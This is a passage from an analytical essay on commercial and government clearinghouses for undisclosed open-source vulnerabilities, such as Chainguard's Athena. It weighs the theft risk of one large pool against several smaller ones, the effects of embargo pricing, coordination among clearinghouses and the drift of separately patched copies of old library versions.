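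But it isn't clear that Athena works this way. Chainguard's website for Athena offers early builds to members in general, while *Follow the money* promises a paying submitter early protection on "their own findings". If early access covers only a company's own findings, each of the ten companies gets 20 early fixes, no matter how large the pool is. Submitters can also limit who learns of a finding, which has the same effect on a smaller scale. Chainguard should say which rule applies, since early access to other members' findings is the best argument for joining a big coalition.

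A common disclosure channel would let maintainers hear from one team, as they would probably prefer, without keeping all the undisclosed flaws in one place. Chainguard and Endor are competitors, but both plan to send fixes to maintainers through Akrites. Chainguard's *Expanding Athena* says this last stage belongs "somewhere neutral" because a fix for the whole ecosystem can't sit inside one vendor.

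The companies that block attacks can also work with several clearinghouses at once. Adding each one takes some effort, because the companies have to agree on procedures and learn to read another feed. That is a good reason to avoid having dozens of clearinghouses and to have them use the same formats, but it doesn't require any single pool of flaws to be especially large.

### One large target or several smaller ones

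Nobody has published the numbers that the security argument depends on, so the ones here are invented. Suppose one pool holds 9,000 flaws and has a 2% chance each year of having them all stolen. The alternative is three pools of 3,000 flaws, each with a 5% chance each year because it has a smaller security budget.

| | One pool | Three pools |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one theft in a year | 2% | 14% |
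| Flaws lost in one theft | 9,000 | 3,000 |
| Average number of flaws lost per year | 180 | 450 |

In this example, the large pool is safer on average, but a theft would be three times as bad. Lorenc emphasises the lower average risk, while Moussouris emphasises the damage a theft would do. She asks why attackers would bother to break into a thousand organisations if they could hit "the bug jackpot all in one place".

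Her question also gives a reason to doubt the 2%. A larger pool attracts more capable attackers, so the chance of theft depends on the pool's size as well as the quality of its defences. If the chance for the large pool rose to 5%, the average loss would be 450 flaws a year in both cases, and the large pool would have no advantage to offset the greater damage from a single theft.

Splitting the store among three clearinghouses may lose much of its benefit if they share nearly all the same partners. A security company that receives advance notice from all three could leak flaws from all of them, and so could an attacker who broke into that company.

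Money doesn't guarantee good judgement, either. SecurityWeek reported that investors valued Chainguard at $3.5 billion in April 2025, yet the company released repaired PHP images before the agreed time. Better defences against break-ins wouldn't have prevented this, because the company itself decided to release them.

### How many is a few?

Lorenc is more convincing when he says there won't be a single pool. IBM is unlikely to hand Lightwell's findings to Chainguard after committing so much money to its own scheme. Competitors will share a disclosure process, as Akrites shows, but they sell early access to fixes.

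There is less evidence about regulators. Lorenc cites APRA, Australia's banking regulator, which he says tells banks both to keep up with the speed of AI and to manage concentration risk, the danger of depending too heavily on one supplier. A bank could satisfy a rule like that while using a dominant clearinghouse if it had a tested plan for replacing it. So regulators may discourage a single pool without prohibiting it.

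Lorenc also thinks no country will send undisclosed flaws in its own critical infrastructure through another country's pool. Gold Eagle fits this prediction. The prediction is hard to reconcile with his conclusion, though, because if every country with a capable security agency wants its own clearinghouse, the world could end up with dozens, which is the outcome he most wants to avoid.

He objects to having dozens of clearinghouses because they would all be working on the same libraries. One might publish a flaw while another was still keeping it secret, and several might send conflicting fixes to the same maintainer. Each pair would also have to negotiate an agreement, so *n* clearinghouses would need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 agreements. Four would need six, and thirty would need 435.

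A central coordinator would need only one agreement with each clearinghouse, so 30 clearinghouses would require 30 agreements. Akrites could play this role for flaws in current code. The difficulty is deciding how much to tell the coordinator. If two clearinghouses reveal only that they each have a serious flaw in the parsing library, they may not be able to tell whether it is the same one. Even that is a useful hint, as Chainguard found when it heard that something was coming in PHP and located the flaw the same night. Clearinghouses would therefore have to trust the coordinator with the details, which would make it another valuable target.

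Lorenc believes that a few large clearinghouses would be stable because nobody gets locked in. A submitter who is unhappy with Chainguard can send new findings elsewhere and be free after one disclosure period. But it is harder to leave for a customer that relies on the repaired software. If the bank has run Chainguard's patched copy of version 2 for three years, it has to find another supplier that has fixed the same flaws and test every replacement before it can switch. This lock-in comes from Chainguard's product, which the clearinghouse makes more attractive.

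### What Chainguard gains

Lorenc answers suspicions about Chainguard's motives by explaining who pays. Athena adds no new charges apart from the fees for embargoes and other restrictions. A company that wants the repaired software buys Chainguard's ordinary products at the ordinary price. Lorenc says Chainguard's duty is first to the world, then to its customers, then to Athena's participants.

The prices mostly follow this ranking, since they encourage short embargoes. But Athena's members get the repaired builds first, even though its participants come last in the ranking.

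Lorenc says that nobody is less protected because someone else paid. But he also writes that Chainguard spends every day of an embargo holding back a finished fix that its customers could use. Both statements can be true only if the submitter would otherwise have kept the finding secret or taken it to a clearinghouse with the same embargo and slower repairs. Lorenc argues that this is the case, and sometimes he will be right. A large bank with lawyers and an anxious board may not hand over a working exploit without conditions. But if the bank would have submitted the finding anyway, its payment delays the fix for everyone else.

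A maximum embargo would be a better safeguard than a fee. Lorenc says Chainguard honours submitters' terms and charges for them, because refusing would only send the finding elsewhere. So the organisation that found the flaw controls how long it stays secret, and that organisation may care more about its own systems than about a rural water plant. If the main clearinghouses agreed on the same limit, a submitter couldn't get a longer embargo by moving from one to another. Such an agreement is easier to reach among a few clearinghouses than among dozens, which may be the best argument for Lorenc's number.

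Lorenc also argues that a company whose only business is a clearinghouse has a reason to prolong the problem, while Chainguard could let Athena become inactive and keep selling software. This argument has some merit, but Chainguard also gains when new flaws are found in the ordinary copies. If new programming methods made most open-source libraries safe, as Lorenc hopes, companies would still want somebody to build and update their software but would have less reason to pay extra for repairs.

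One clear advantage of commercial custody is that somebody is paying for it. Lorenc says a bank's security chief repeatedly urged him to charge more, apparently because the bank wanted Athena to survive. Gold Eagle has to work within existing federal budgets, and its critics already doubt it can afford enough analysts.

### Could a nonprofit do it?

A nonprofit has no repaired software to sell, so it is easier to trust with decisions about timing. The obvious candidate is the Linux Foundation, which is already going to hold some undisclosed flaws through Akrites. But its money comes largely from technology companies, including several that run or belong to rival clearinghouses. It is also home to FINOS, and so to OSERA. Giving it every other finding would create the single large target that Lorenc and Moussouris fear.

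A nonprofit would also struggle to keep the flaws away from vendors. Chainguard can't build a patch for the title bug without knowing what the bug is, and Cloudflare can't write a blocking rule without some of the same details. The sensible goal is to limit what each organisation holds and for how long. A vendor could keep a finding while it prepares the fix, then pass any flaw in current code to a neutral body that decides the disclosure date with the maintainers. Government could warn the organisations most at risk and press them to install the fix. Outside auditors could check that each store is secure and that old findings are removed from it.

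This would still leave Chainguard with a lot of influence over flaws that affect only old versions, because no maintainer is waiting for the fix. These flaws have the fewest outside checks so far, although they need them more than the others do.

### Copies that drift apart

Chainguard warns on Athena's website that, without a coalition, every cloud company and security team will quietly make its own patched copy of the same libraries, with "no shared truth about what's actually fixed". The danger is real, but Athena, Lightwell and Endor could easily add to it, since each supplies its own patches.

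Suppose all three patch the title bug in version 2 of the parsing library. The first patch might reject files with long titles, the second might shorten the titles, and the third might set aside more memory. All three stop the known attack, but the same loan document now gives different results in three copies of version 2. An application tested with one copy may fail with another. If researchers later discover a way around one of the patches, users won't be able to tell from an ordinary notice about version 2 whether their copy is affected.

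Once the maintainers have fixed a flaw in current code, Endor's customers are supposed to return to the official release, and Chainguard usually replaces its own patch with the maintainers', so the different copies converge. Version 2 will have no official release to return to, so its copies may diverge further with each new repair. That makes Endor's promise of "a patch, not a fork" much harder to keep for version 2, because a temporary patch that nobody replaces becomes a fork in practice.

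Lorenc said at Athena's launch that the scheme wouldn't be perfect but that "fragmentation is worse". To prevent fragmentation, the clearinghouses would have to agree on one patch for each old version, or at least exchange their patches and exploit tests on disclosure day. Chainguard already plans to publish patch files for flaws found only in old versions. Its rivals could adopt those files instead of writing their own, if they trusted the quality and were willing to give up a selling point.
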